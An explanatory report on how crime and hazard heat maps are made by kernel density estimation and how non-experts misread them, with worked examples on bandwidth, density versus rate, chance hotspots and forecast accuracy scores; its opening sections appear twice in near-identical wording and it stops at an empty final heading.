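# How non-experts read probability heat maps, and where they misread them

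## How a heat map is made and what its colours stand for

A heat map uses a smooth colour surface to show how concentrated events are, or how large a modelled quantity is, at each place. Police analysts make heat maps to find clusters of crime, and epidemiologists make them to find clusters of disease. Geological and weather agencies publish similar maps that show the chance of strong shaking or high wind. The name comes from the colours, which *Understanding the Heat Map* (DeBoer, 2015) describes as usually running from yellow through orange to red, so that the map seems to get hotter as the values rise.

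In *Making a Hotspot Map*, a set of teaching notes at the University of Pennsylvania, Ridgeway, Moyer and Goh (2025) used 557,660 assaults from about 24.6 years of Chicago's crime records. When they plotted the assaults of a single ward as dots, the dots covered the ward and crime seemed to be everywhere. Their heat map of the whole city is much easier to read. A few bright patches stand out from a dim background, and the legend gives assaults per square kilometre per year, in steps of 20 up to 180.

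People bring practical questions to a map like this. In *Are We Asking the Right Questions?*, Haque, Saxena and colleagues (2024) showed a similar map of Milwaukee to residents and police officers. Residents thought it could help them choose a house or a school district. Officers wanted to work out how many patrol cars they needed, and one talked about checking the calls for service between midnight and 3 a.m. before sending anyone. Nobody can answer these questions from the Chicago map alone, because it doesn't show the time of day, how many people live in or pass through each patch, or what a patrol car would change.

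### From points to a surface

The usual way to make a heat map from points is kernel density estimation, which spreads each point into a small hill and then adds up the hills.

The idea is easiest to see on a single street. Ridgeway and colleagues imagine one six kilometres long, with eight crimes on it. Over each crime they place a bell-shaped curve with an area of exactly 1, so that each crime still counts once but its weight now extends some way up and down the street. The width of the bell is the bandwidth, here 0.35 km. No crime took place at the 2.5 km mark, but several bells reach it. The crime at 2.7 km contributes 0.97, the one at 2.0 km contributes 0.41, and those at 3.1 and 1.8 km add 0.26 and 0.15. The other four add next to nothing. The total is 1.8 crimes per kilometre, and that is the height of the curve at that spot. (The notes go on to divide this by the six kilometres of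 street, which is a slip, because the sum is already per kilometre. It is easy to lose hold of the units of a density, even for people who teach it.)

On a map the bells become hills. The formula, which Chen (2017), in *A Tutorial on Kernel Density Estimation and Recent Advances*, gives for any number of dimensions, looks like this in two:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n h^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right)$$

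Here *x* is the place where we want the surface's height, *xᵢ* is the location of the *i*-th event, *n* is the number of events and *h* is the bandwidth. Dividing by *h* inside the brackets measures each distance in bandwidths instead of metres. *K* is the kernel, the shape of the hill, which has a volume of 1. A hill twice as wide covers four times as much ground, so it must be a quarter as high to keep the same volume, which is why *h* is squared in front. Dividing by *n* then gives the whole surface a volume of 1. Chen notes that the choice of kernel makes little difference to the result, but the bandwidth matters a great deal, because a small one leaves the surface full of wiggles and a large one flattens real features.

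Mapping software does the same thing on a grid. Esri's *How Kernel Density works*, the manual page for a widely sold program, describes each hill as highest at its point and falling to zero at the "search radius", the program's name for the bandwidth. The program adds up the heights of all the hills at the centre of each grid cell and multiplies by the number of points, so that the surface adds up to the number of events instead of 1. DeBoer describes a cruder method, in which the program draws a circle around each point and counts how many circles overlap in each cell. This is equivalent to using hills with flat tops and vertical sides.

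Colour is added last. For Chicago, Ridgeway and colleagues computed *f* on a grid of 200 by 200 cells, each about 170 by 211 metres. They multiplied each value by the number of assaults, divided it by the number of years, and converted square metres to square kilometres. They then grouped the results into bands and gave each band a colour. The first version of the map had colour over Lake Michigan, where nobody had reported assaults, because the hills along the shore extended over the water. They trimmed off that part. Colour can also spread into empty areas inland, where it is harder to notice. DeBoer shows a map of golf courses in South Carolina with a strongly coloured patch that contains no golf courses. The patch is coloured because the circles around courses on either side overlap there.

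A hotspot is an area that stands out as high on such a map, and someone has to choose the threshold. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2018) report in *A Spatio-Temporal Kernel Density Estimation Framework for Predictive Crime Hotspot Mapping* that analysts have traditionally used an arbitrary cut-off, such as the top 20% of cells. Under that rule, hotspots cover about a fifth of the map however little crime the city has. For one of their Chicago maps, Ridgeway and colleagues kept only places with more than 80 assaults per square kilometre per year. A city with few assaults might have no hotspots by that standard.

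### What a colour may stand for

The Chicago surface shows density, the number of events per unit of area, without adjusting for how many people or buildings are there. Statisticians call *f* a "probability density", but its height at a point is not a probability. A point has no area, so the chance that the next assault happens at exactly that point is zero. To get a probability for a neighbourhood, one multiplies the height of *f* in each of its small cells by the cell's area and adds up the results. The total is the neighbourhood's share of all the assaults, after smoothing. If the future resembles the past, it is also the probability that the next assault in the city will happen there. Ridgeway and colleagues did this sum for their whole grid and got 0.997. This is slightly less than 1, as one would expect when some of the outermost hills extend past the grid's edge.

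The other way to use a density is to convert it to an expected count, the number of events expected in a given area over a given period. Esri's *Kernel Density (Spatial Analyst Tools)* lets the map-maker choose between "Densities" and "Expected counts". An expected count is the density multiplied by the area of a cell. The map looks the same either way, but the counts depend on the cell size, so halving the width of the cells reduces the count in each to about a quarter.

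If events occur independently at a steady average rate, an expected count of *m* also gives the probability of at least one event, which is 1 − e^(−*m*). The US Geological Survey's *What is earthquake hazard?* uses floods as an example. For someone who lives for 50 years on a plain that floods once a century on average, the expected number of floods is 0.5, and the chance of seeing at least one is 39%.

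One example is a cell of the Chicago grid, about 0.036 square kilometres in area, where the surface value is 100 assaults per square kilometre per year.

| Quantity for this one cell | Value |
|---|---|
| Expected count in a year | 3.6 assaults |
| Probability of at least one assault in a year | 97% |
| Probability of at least one assault in a given week | 7% |
| Probability that a given Chicago assault falls in this cell | about 1 in 6,300 |

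Every row of the table describes the same patch in the same colour. Two people who put the chance of an assault there at 97% and 7% may both be right, if the first means over a year and the second over a week. The percentages are slightly off because the formula assumes that crimes occur independently, and they don't. Hu and colleagues point out that recent victims are more likely than others to become victims again. When crimes cluster like this, the chance of at least one is usually lower than the formula gives.

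None of these numbers is the chance that a particular person gets hurt. Estimating that chance requires a rate, which is the number of events per person, household or other exposed unit in a stated period. (Ridgeway and colleagues sometimes call their density a "crime rate", as many people do, but it isn't divided by population.) Even a rate depends on whom the map-maker counts. A rate per resident includes crimes against tourists but leaves tourists out of the population. Newsday reported that Midtown South had the most crimes per 1,000 residents of any New York precinct in 2013, at 110.5, which a city councilman found unsurprising given how many tourists go there.

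Maps of natural dangers usually show hazard, the chance that a harmful event of a given strength occurs at a place in a stated period. Mapmakers express hazard as an exceedance probability, which is the chance that shaking, ash or wind will reach or pass some level in that period. A map can colour only one of the level, the probability and the period, so its maker has to fix the other two. *The influence of probabilistic volcanic hazard map properties on hazard communication* (Thompson, Lindsay and Gaillard, 2015) maps volcanic ash in two ways. One map fixes the level at 1 mm of ash and colours the probability of getting at least that much. The other fixes the probability at 25% and colours the thickness of the ash.

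The familiar American earthquake maps are of the second type. A colour might mean that the shaking with a 5% chance of being exceeded in 50 years is between 4 and 8% of the force of gravity. The probability is the same everywhere on the map, and the deepest colour marks the places with the strongest shaking at that probability. USGS's *Earthquake Hazards 201* says these "are not actually probability maps".

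Risk is the chance and size of harm to someone or something. *Understanding disaster risk*, on the United Nations reference site PreventionWeb, derives it from the hazard, exposure (who and what is in the way) and vulnerability (how easily they come to harm). USGS's *Introduction to the National Seismic Hazard Maps* gives the example of two towns beside the same fault. Both face the same hazard, but only Town A's buildings can withstand the shaking, so Town B has the higher risk. A hazard map would give both towns the same colour, and the page states that the map "cannot show you your earthquake risk".

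### Past events, forecasts and districts

A crime or disease map made by kernel density estimation is a smoothed record of past events, not a forecast. Police who use one to decide where to patrol also assume, as Hu and colleagues spell out, that areas with a lot of crime will continue to have a lot of crime for some time. There are decent reasons to assume this, since targets and offenders tend to stay where they are, but the mapping method does not supply them.

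Other maps show the output of a forecast model, so their colours refer to the future. The USGS combines millions of possible earthquake scenarios, using known faults, past earthquakes and the way shaking fades with distance. *Effective uncertainty visualization for aftershock forecast maps* (2022) tested maps whose colours stand for a model's expected number of aftershocks at each location.

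## How a heat map is made and what its colours stand for

A heat map uses a smooth colour surface to show how concentrated events are, or how large a modelled quantity is, at each place. Police analysts make them to find clusters of crime, and epidemiologists make them to find clusters of disease cases. Geological and weather agencies publish similar maps that show the chance of strong shaking or high wind. The name comes from the colours. *Understanding the Heat Map* (DeBoer 2015) describes the usual scheme as running from yellow through orange to red, so that the map seems to get hotter as the values rise.

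*Making a Hotspot Map* (Ridgeway, Moyer and Goh, 2025), a set of teaching notes from the University of Pennsylvania, uses 557,660 assaults from about 24.6 years of Chicago crime records. On a dot map of a single ward's assaults, the dots cover the ward and crime seems to be everywhere. The heat map of the whole city is much easier to read. It shows a few bright patches against a dim background, and its legend gives assaults per square kilometre per year, in steps of 20 up to 180.

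People bring practical questions to a map like this. In *Are We Asking the Right Questions?*, Haque, Saxena and colleagues (2024) showed residents and police officers a similar map of Milwaukee. Residents thought it could help them choose a house or a school district. Officers wanted to work out how many patrol cars they needed, and one talked about checking the calls for service between midnight and 3 a.m. before sending anyone. Readers can't answer these questions from the Chicago map alone, because it doesn't show the time of day, how many people live in or pass through each patch, or what a patrol car would change.

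### From points to a surface

The usual way to make a heat map from points is kernel density estimation, which spreads each point into a small hill and then adds up the hills.

The idea is easiest to see on a single street. Ridgeway and colleagues imagine one six kilometres long, with eight crimes on it. Over each crime they place a bell-shaped curve with an area of exactly 1, so that each crime still counts once but its weight now extends some way up and down the street. The bandwidth, here 0.35 km, sets the width of the bell. No crime took place at the 2.5 km mark, but several bells reach it. The crime at 2.7 km contributes 0.97, the one at 2.0 km contributes 0.41, and those at 3.1 and 1.8 km add 0.26 and 0.15. The other four add next to nothing. The total is 1.8 crimes per kilometre, and that is the height of the curve at that spot. (The notes go on to divide this by the six kilometres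 of street, which is a slip, because the sum is already per kilometre. It is easy to lose hold of the units of a density, even for people who teach it.)

On a map the bells become hills. The formula, which Chen (2017), in *A Tutorial on Kernel Density Estimation and Recent Advances*, gives for any number of dimensions, looks like this in two:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n h^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right)$$

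*x* is any place on the map, *f*(*x*) is the height of the surface there, *xᵢ* is the location of the *i*-th event, and *n* is the number of events. *h* is the bandwidth, and dividing by it inside the brackets measures each distance in bandwidths instead of metres. *K* is the kernel, the shape of the hill, which has a volume of 1. A hill twice as wide covers four times as much ground, so it must be a quarter as high to keep the same volume, which is why *h* is squared in front. Dividing by *n* gives the whole surface a volume of 1. Chen notes that the choice of kernel makes little difference but the bandwidth matters a great deal, because a small one leaves the surface full of wiggles and a large one flattens real features.

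Mapping software does the same thing on a grid. Esri's *How Kernel Density works*, a manual page for the mapping program ArcGIS, describes a hill over each point that is highest at the point and falls to zero at the "search radius", ArcGIS's name for the bandwidth. The program adds up the heights of all the hills over the centre of each grid cell. It also multiplies by the number of points, so that the surface adds up to the number of events rather than to 1. DeBoer describes a cruder method, in which the program draws a circle around each point and counts how many circles overlap in each cell. This is equivalent to using hills with flat tops and vertical sides.

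The last step is to assign colours. For Chicago, Ridgeway and colleagues computed *f* on a grid of 200 by 200 cells, each about 170 by 211 metres. They multiplied each value by the number of assaults, divided it by the number of years, and converted it from per square metre to per square kilometre. They then grouped the results into bands and gave each band a colour. The first version of the map had colour over Lake Michigan, although the records contain no assaults on the water, because the hills along the shore extended past it. They trimmed off the parts over the lake. The same thing can happen inland, where it is harder to notice. DeBoer shows a map of golf courses in South Carolina with strong colour in places that have no golf courses, because the circles around neighbouring courses overlap there.

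A hotspot is an area that counts as high on such a map, and someone has to choose the cut-off. Analysts have traditionally used an arbitrary one, such as the top 20% of cells (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2018, *A Spatio-Temporal Kernel Density Estimation Framework for Predictive Crime Hotspot Mapping*). Under that rule, hotspots cover about a fifth of any city's map, however little crime it has. For one of their Chicago maps, Ridgeway and colleagues used a fixed cut-off instead, keeping only places with more than 80 assaults per square kilometre per year. A city with few assaults might have no hotspots by that standard.

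### What a colour may stand for

The Chicago surface shows density, meaning events per unit of area, without adjusting for the number of people or buildings there. Statisticians call *f* a "probability density", but its height at a point is not a probability. A point has no area, so the chance that the next assault happens at exactly that point is zero. To get a probability for a neighbourhood, one multiplies the height of *f* in each of its small cells by the cell's area and adds up the results. The total is the neighbourhood's share of all the assaults, after smoothing. If the future resembles the past, it is also the probability that the next assault in the city will happen there. Ridgeway and colleagues did this sum for their whole grid and got 0.997, which is about as close to 1 as expected when some of the outermost hills extend past the edge of the grid.

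Multiplying a density by an area can also give an expected count, the number of events expected there over a given period. Esri's *Kernel Density (Spatial Analyst Tools)* lets the map-maker choose between "Densities" and "Expected counts", which are the densities multiplied by the area of a cell. The map looks the same either way, but the counts depend on the size of the cells. A cell half as wide has about a quarter of the expected count.

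If events occur independently at a steady average rate and the expected number is *m*, the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−*m*). *What is earthquake hazard?*, from the US Geological Survey (USGS), uses flooding as an example. If someone lives for 50 years on a plain that floods once a century on average, the expected number of floods in that time is 0.5, and the chance of seeing at least one is 39%.

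In one cell of the Chicago grid, which covers about 0.036 square kilometres, the surface has a value of 100 assaults per square kilometre per year.

| Quantity for this one cell | Value |
|---|---|
| Expected count in a year | 3.6 assaults |
| Probability of at least one assault in a year | 97% |
| Probability of at least one assault in a given week | 7% |
| Probability that a given Chicago assault falls in this cell | about 1 in 6,300 |

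Every row of the table describes the same patch in the same colour. Someone who says there is a 97% chance of an assault there and someone who says 7% may both be right, if the first means within a year and the second within a week. The percentages are approximate, because the formula treats crimes as independent and they are not. Hu and colleagues point out that recent victims are more likely to become victims again, and when events cluster like this, the chance of at least one is usually lower than the formula gives.

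None of these numbers is the chance that a particular person gets hurt. Estimating that chance requires a rate, meaning the number of events per person, household or other unit exposed, in a stated period. (Ridgeway and colleagues sometimes call their density a "crime rate", as many people do, but it is not divided by the number of people.) Even a rate depends on whom the map-maker counts. Newsday reported that in 2013 the New York precinct with the most crimes per 1,000 residents was Midtown South, at 110.5, and that a city councilman found this unsurprising given how popular the area is with tourists. That rate includes crimes against tourists but divides only by the number of residents.

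Maps of natural dangers usually show hazard, the chance that a harmful event of a given strength occurs at a place in a stated period. Their makers express it as an exceedance probability, the chance that shaking, ash or wind will reach or pass some level. This involves a level, a probability and a period, and the maker normally colours the map by one of them and fixes the other two. *The influence of probabilistic volcanic hazard map properties on hazard communication* (Thompson, Lindsay and Gaillard, 2015) maps volcanic ash in two ways. On one map, the colours show the probability of getting at least 1 mm of ash. On the other, the probability is fixed at 25% and the colours show the thickness of the ash.

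The earthquake maps behind American building codes use the same probability everywhere, and their colours show the strength of shaking that has that probability of being exceeded. A colour might mean that a place has a 5% chance, over 50 years, of shaking stronger than some value between 4 and 8% of gravity. The top colour marks the places where that value is highest. USGS's *Earthquake Hazards 201* says that these "are not actually probability maps".

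Risk is the chance and size of harm to someone or something. *Understanding disaster risk*, on the United Nations reference site PreventionWeb, derives it from the hazard, exposure (who and what is in the way) and vulnerability (how easily they come to harm). USGS's *Introduction to the National Seismic Hazard Maps* uses the example of two imaginary towns beside the same fault. Both face the same hazard, but only Town A's buildings can withstand the shaking, so Town B has the higher risk. A hazard map would give the two towns the same colour, and the page states that its own map "cannot show you your earthquake risk".

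### Past events, forecasts and districts

A crime or disease map made by kernel density estimation is a smoothed record of past events, not a forecast. Police who use such a map to plan patrols also assume, as Hu and colleagues spell out, that areas with a lot of crime will continue to have a lot of crime for some time. The mapping method does not establish this, but it is plausible because targets and offenders tend to stay where they are.

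Other maps are made with a forecast model, so their colours describe the future. USGS makes its earthquake maps by combining information from millions of scenarios, based on known faults, past earthquakes and how the ground responds to shaking. In *Effective uncertainty visualization for aftershock forecast maps* (2022), the colours stand for a model's forecast of the expected number of aftershocks at each location.

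The storm maps in the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Force Wind Speed Probs* series combine the official forecast of a storm with the errors of recent years' forecasts to show the chance of sustained winds of at least 39 mph at each point. All the maps cover periods that start at the same time, and each period is 12 hours longer than the one before, up to five days. The probability at a given place therefore never falls from one map to the next, even if the storm is weakening.

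People also use "heat map" loosely for maps that shade whole districts, which cartographers call choropleth maps. DeBoer counts this as an error. New York's online crime map shows how the two get mixed up. BK Reader's *NYPD Interactive Crime Map* (2013) explained that the map offered three views of the same crimes, with precincts shaded by crimes per 1,000 residents, points of different sizes, and a "heat map". But Google (2014), whose software the city used, used "heat map" for the shading by crimes per 1,000 residents. A library guide from John Jay College adds that users saw the shaded precincts when they zoomed out, and the points or the heat map when they zoomed in. Zooming in to the heat map therefore changed what the colours stood for, from a rate per resident to the concentration of crimes on the ground.

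### Shading, bins and lines

The same surface can look quite different depending on how it is drawn. Thompson and colleagues prepared several versions of one ash map for interviews. In continuous shading, the colour changes gradually with the value, so the map keeps small differences, but a reader may struggle to match them to the legend. A binned map groups the values into a few classes and gives each class one colour. This makes the legend easy to use, but it hides differences within a class and exaggerates those at its edges. With a class of 25 to 34%, places at 26% and 34% look identical, while a place at 35% gets a new colour. Classes can also be wide. On the map of ash thickness, one colour covers everything from 1 to 10 mm.

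The third style uses isopleths, lines that join places of equal value, like height contours on a hiking map. Thompson and colleagues drew and labelled one at every 5% interval. Map-makers often combine styles. On the Chicago map, for example, each space between neighbouring isopleths has a single colour.

The colour scale is a separate choice. A sequential scale runs in one direction, for instance from pale to dark red. A diverging scale runs in two directions from a midpoint, like the blue-yellow-red version of the ash map. Diverging scales suit quantities with a meaningful midpoint, such as change since last year, where blue can mean a fall and red a rise. The chance of ash has no such midpoint unless someone chooses a value to serve as one.

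### Readers and misreadings

In this report, a non-expert is someone without training in the statistics behind the map. Most residents fit that description. A police commander or an emergency planner who knows the city or the volcano thoroughly but has never had to choose a bandwidth may also fit it.

Four misreadings matter most for such a reader:

1. Taking density for risk: the reader assumes that a place with many events is a place where each person is in more danger.
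2. Taking colour for quantity or danger: the reader goes by how dark or how red a patch looks, whatever the legend assigns to that colour.
3. Overlooking the settings: the reader treats the surface as a plain fact about the city, when the bandwidth, the cut-off and the classes all helped to shape it.
4. Being too sure where the hotspots are: the reader shows overconfidence, meaning more certainty about their location than the accuracy of the judgement warrants.

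## What the statistics allow a reader to conclude

A red patch on a burglary heat map is not enough to conclude that burglaries happened at that spot, that households there run a high risk, that something about the place attracts burglars, or that the next burglary will happen there. Four small calculations show why. To learn which of these conclusions readers actually draw, researchers have to ask them.

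### One hotspot or two

Suppose a town had 20 burglaries at nearly the same spot last year, and another 20 clustered just as tightly 1,000 m away. An analyst maps them with a Gaussian kernel, the bell-shaped hill used earlier for the crimes along a street. The kernel's bandwidth *h* is its standard deviation (Davies, Marshall and Hazelton, 2017, *Tutorial on kernel estimation of continuous spatial and spatiotemporal relative risk*). At a distance *d* from its centre, the hill is e^(−*d*²/2*h*²) of its full height.

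The analyst finds the height of the surface by adding the two clusters' hills. The table gives the result as a multiple of one cluster's full height.

| Place | *h* = 400 m | *h* = 600 m |
|---|---|---|
| Over each cluster | 1 + 0.044 = 1.04 | 1 + 0.249 = 1.25 |
| Midway between them | 2 × 0.458 = 0.92 | 2 × 0.707 = 1.41 |

With a bandwidth of 400 m, the surface dips between the clusters and the map has two hotspots. With a bandwidth of 600 m, the map has one hotspot, which peaks midway between the clusters, where no events occurred.

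Two tight clusters of burglaries 1 km apart merge into one hotspot when the bandwidth *h* reaches 500 m. Smoothing turns each cluster into a bell curve with standard deviation *h*, which bends downwards within one standard deviation of its centre and upwards beyond that. The surface therefore dips midway between the clusters only if they are more than 2*h* apart. Real clusters are more scattered, so they merge at a smaller bandwidth. If the burglaries in each cluster are normally distributed with standard deviation *s*, the smoothed hill has a standard deviation of √(*h*² + *s*²). With *s* = 300 m and *h* = 400 m, this is 500 m, and the two hotspots are on the point of merging.

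A bandwidth in metres also means different things in different programs. Chainey, Tompson and Uhlig (2008), in *The Utility of Hotspot Mapping for Predicting Spatial Patterns of Crime*, describe the quartic kernel as the common choice for crime maps. Its height at distance *d* from the centre is (1 − *d*²/*r*²)², which falls to zero at the radius *r*. With a radius of 600 m, the height midway between the clusters is only 0.19, compared with 1 over each cluster. Two analysts could therefore both report a bandwidth of 600 m, yet one map would show a single hotspot and the other would show two.

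### Many burglaries or a high risk

The second calculation compares two areas of one square kilometre each.

| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Burglaries in a year | 60 | 20 |
| Households | 12,000 | 1,000 |
| Density, per km² | 60 | 20 |
| Rate, per 1,000 households | 5 | 20 |

A heat map of density would show A as the hotspot because it has three times as many burglaries per square kilometre as B, but B has four times as many per household. A sergeant with one patrol car might sensibly go by density and send it to A, where 60 burglaries occur within easy reach. Someone choosing a home has more reason to worry about B, because the rate per household is higher there.

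Even the rate is only an average. *Current practices in spatial analysis of cancer data* (Bell, Hoskins and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of American states where both smoking and deaths from lung cancer are common. The state figures alone cannot show that the people who died were the smokers. Similarly, all 20 of B's burglaries might have happened on one badly lit estate.

Epidemiologists can make this comparison at every point of a map with a relative-risk surface:

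$$r(x) = \frac{f(x)}{g(x)}$$

Here *f* is the density of the cases and *g* is the density of the people or households exposed, both scaled to a volume of 1. If A and B make up the whole town, A has 75% of the burglaries and 92.3% of the households, so its relative risk is 0.81. B has 25% of the burglaries and 7.7% of the households, so its relative risk is 3.25. Dividing each area's rate by the town's overall rate of 6.15 per 1,000 gives the same numbers. Davies and colleagues usually plot the logarithm of *r*, so zero means cases are as common as one would expect from the local population.

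The ratio becomes unstable where *g* is small. Suppose the town also has an outlying square with ten households. One burglary there gives a rate of 100 per 1,000, about 16 times the town's, and none gives a rate of zero. One burglary can therefore move the square from one end of the colour scale to the other.

Davies and colleagues ran into this problem when they mapped 761 cases of primary biliary cirrhosis, a liver disease, in north-east England against 3,020 controls representing the population at risk. A narrower bandwidth would have shown more detail in the crowded parts of the region, but made the surface unstable in the sparse parts and produced false hotspots there. They instead used an adaptive bandwidth, which makes the hills wider where there are fewer points; in their version, a place with a quarter of the density gets hills twice as wide. Their maps consistently showed a raised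 risk in a densely populated area along the eastern border. One map also marked a few pockets in the south, which they treated with caution because the pockets were tiny and close to the edge of the map.

For burglary, *g* is fairly easy to find, because a census counts households. For street robbery, *g* should describe the people out on the street, and few cities have data on where those people are at each hour.

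### Hotspots by chance

In the third calculation, 100 events fall at random into 100 equal cells. Each event has a 99% chance of missing a given cell, so the probability that the cell stays empty is 0.99^100, or 36.6%. The same kind of calculation gives the rest of the table.

| Events in the cell | Expected number of cells |
|---|---|
| 0 | 36.6 |
| 1 | 37.0 |
| 2 | 18.5 |
| 3 | 6.1 |
| 4 or more | 1.8 |

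All the cells on the map are equally dangerous, yet more than a third are blank and about two have at least four times the average number of events. If an analyst colours the top 20% of cells, the traditional cut-off, these hotspots contain about half of all the events. Only about 20 of the next 100 random events would fall in them. The share of past events inside a hotspot is a poor measure of its importance, because the analyst chose those cells for having many events.

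*Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) describes the clustering of crime in cities as well documented enough to be called the "law of crime concentration". But chance matters most when there are few events, either because they are rare or because the map covers a short time. Chainey and colleagues made some of their test maps of two London boroughs, Camden and Islington, from a single day's crime. The boroughs had 6,300 residential burglaries in 2002, or about 17 a day, and any surface made from 17 points will have peaks.

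### The hottest cell and the next event

In the fourth calculation, a city is divided into 400 equal cells, and the hottest cell has 3% of all burglaries. The average cell has 0.25%, so the hottest has 12 times as many burglaries as average. But if the future resembles the past, there is a 97% chance that the next burglary will happen somewhere else. A cell is the hottest if it has more burglaries than any other, and with 400 cells that may not take a large share.

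If a heat map gives a cell a 3% chance of containing the city's next burglary, and the city has 500 burglaries a year, about 15 of them will happen in that cell. The low percentage therefore doesn't mean the cell is safe. A reader can be nearly certain that the cell will have another burglary this year, but would be wrong to expect the city's next burglary to happen there.

Chainey and colleagues measured what share of later crimes occurred in real hotspots. They mapped three months of crime in the two boroughs, marked the hottest 3% of the area, and counted the crimes there in the following month, January 2003.

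| Type of crime | Crimes in the month | In the hottest 3% of the area | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residential burglary | 470 | 39 | 8% |
| Theft of vehicles | 307 | 30 | 10% |
| Theft from vehicles | 962 | 115 | 12% |
| Street crime | 460 | 91 | 20% |

All four maps captured more than the 3% of crimes expected from an area picked at random, but 92% of the burglaries happened outside the hotspots. Street crime was easier to forecast, probably because it concentrates around shops, bars and markets, which stay in the same place. Chainey and colleagues remark that the burglary and street-crime maps may look equally persuasive. The street-crime map captured more than twice the share of crimes, but a reader cannot see that from the colours.

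### Cut-offs, colours and zoom

The two clusters of 20 burglaries also show the effect of a cut-off. A Gaussian hill made from 20 events has a full height of 20/(2π*h*²), where *h* is the bandwidth. This is 19.9 burglaries per square kilometre with a bandwidth of 400 m, and 8.8 with 600 m. Multiplying these heights by the sums in the first table gives the height of the surface in burglaries per square kilometre per year.

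| Place | *h* = 400 m | *h* = 600 m |
|---|---|---|
| Over each cluster | 20.8 | 11.0 |
| Midway between them | 18.2 | 12.5 |

With a cut-off of 20, the map with the narrower bandwidth has two hotspots and the map with the wider bandwidth has none. At 15, the two hotspots on the narrower-bandwidth map join into one long patch, while the other map still has none. At 10, each map has one hotspot. The same 40 burglaries can therefore produce zero, one or two hotspots, depending on the bandwidth and cut-off.

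The Chicago maps also show how smoothing lowers the peaks. Ridgeway and colleagues first mapped the city's assaults by counting them in hexagons 500 m across. The colour classes on that map went up to 450 assaults per square kilometre per year, while those on their smoothed map stop at 180.

Many programs set the cut-off for hotspots from the data. Under equal-interval classing, the program divides the range of values into equal steps, often five, and the analyst treats the top step as hot. If the highest value is 100, hotspots start at 80. If a new shopping centre then raises one spot to 200, hotspots start at 160, and a street with an unchanged value of 90 no longer counts as one. Under quantile classing, each class gets the same number of cells, so with five classes the hotspots are the top 20% of cells.

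Stretching the colours has a similar effect. If a program always gives its deepest red to the highest value on the map, the busiest corner of a village looks the same as the busiest corner of a city. Readers can compare the two only by checking both legends, unless the maps share a colour scale.

Zooming can also change the map. DeBoer shows the same San Francisco taxi pick-ups at three zoom levels of a Google map, and the pattern of hotspots is different at each level. The code sets the radius at 20 screen units, so the distance it covers on the ground changes with the zoom. On most web maps, zooming out by one step doubles that distance, for example from 300 m to 600 m.

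Under the simple method that DeBoer describes, in which the program counts overlapping circles, zooming out would turn the two burglary hotspots into one without any change in the data. At 300 m, the clusters' circles stay apart. At 600 m, the circles overlap in a narrow strip midway between the clusters, and the strip gets a value of 40 while the clusters themselves get 20. At 1,200 m, each cluster lies inside the other's circles and a single patch covers both.

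### How well the maps forecast

Researchers can test a crime map by marking its hotspots and then counting later crimes inside them. The hit rate is the share of later crimes that fall in the hotspots. Large hotspots get high hit rates easily, and one that covered the whole city would score 100%. Chainey and colleagues therefore introduced the prediction accuracy index, or PAI:

$$\text{PAI} = \frac{n/N}{a/A}$$

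The PAI is the hit rate (*n*/*N*, the share of later crimes that fell inside the hotspots) divided by the share of the study area that the hotspots cover (*a*/*A*). The expected score for an area picked at random is 1. For the London burglaries, the hotspots covered 3% of the area and contained 8.3% of the crimes, which gives a PAI of 2.77.

Across four types of crime and many time periods, kernel density maps had an average PAI of 2.90 for forecasts starting on 1 January 2003 and 3.41 for those starting on 13 March. Maps of grid squares scored between 2.00 and 2.63, and maps that drew ellipses around clusters scored between 1.24 and 2.25. Kernel density maps scored highest for every type of crime. But Chainey and colleagues made them using only one program's default bandwidths, so the comparison doesn't show how much the settings matter.

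Hart and Zandbergen (2012) varied the settings in *Effects of Data Quality on Predictive Hotspot Mapping*. They made hotspots from 2007 crimes in six American police areas and scored them on the crimes of 2008. For kernel density maps of Charlotte-Mecklenburg, in North Carolina, they tried ten bandwidths from 50 to 500 m and five cut-offs. With a bandwidth of 50 m, the PAI for assaults was 61.0 when the cut-off was the average value and 358.3 when it was five times the average. (The report calls this setting "cell size" but introduces it as a threshold.)

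A PAI of 358 reflects the small size of the hotspots more than the amount of crime they capture. Since no hit rate can exceed 100%, hotspots with that score cannot cover more than 0.28% of the area. Lower cut-offs gave lower PAIs but higher hit rates. Wider bandwidths also raised the hit rate, though doubling the bandwidth did not double it.

Another reason to be careful with such small hotspots is that the crimes may be mapped in the wrong place. Hart and Zandbergen checked how accurately software placed crimes on a map from their street addresses. With the best street data, the median error was about 60 m. With every dataset they tried, at least 5% of crimes were more than 240 m from their true position. A map with a 50 m bandwidth can therefore show detail finer than the typical error in its data.

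The choice between scores also matters in Belgrade. Milic, Popovic and colleagues (2019), in *The Influence of Data Classification Methods on Predictive Accuracy*, mapped 140 robberies from one municipality and tested the hotspots on the following three years. With a bandwidth of 165 m, the same surface gave these average results:

| How the analyst chose the hotspots | Hit rate | PAI |
|---|---|---|
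| Top class of five, equal intervals | 7% | 41 |
| Top class of five, quantiles | 53% | 6 |
| More than three times the mean | 31% | 9 |

Dividing the hit rate by the PAI gives the share of the area that the hotspots cover. The equal-interval hotspots covered about 0.2% of the area and the quantile hotspots nearly 9%, almost fifty times as much. Both results describe the same forecast, so an advocate of the map could quote whichever sounded better.

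These scores are also unreliable because they are based on few robberies. The published hit rates are consistent with a total of 61 robberies over the three test years, four of them in the equal-interval hotspots. In 2012, one robbery more or less would have changed the PAI by about 35. Milic and colleagues recommend the cut-off of three times the mean because its hotspots are neither too small to matter nor too large to patrol. That seems sensible for Belgrade, but it is as much a judgement about policing as a statistical result.

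The shape of the hills may matter too. Hart and Zandbergen (2014) report in *Kernel density estimation and hotspot mapping* that the shape of the kernel had a considerable effect on forecast accuracy, the bandwidth had some effect, and the cell size had little or none. This does not necessarily contradict Chen's advice that the kernel's shape matters little, because Chen was discussing how closely a surface matches the true density, while Hart and Zandbergen were scoring hotspots on later crimes. Part of the effect Hart and Zandbergen found may also come from the problem with the 600 m bandwidths, since kernels with the same nominal radius can smooth by very different amounts.

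*Exploring Violent and Property Crime Geographically* compared smoothed kernel density maps with simple counts in a large Swedish municipality. The counts predicted every type of crime quite well, and the study concluded that the more complex method may not be needed. A smooth surface is easier to look at than a grid of counts, but it isn't necessarily a better guide to where crime will happen.

### Choosing a bandwidth

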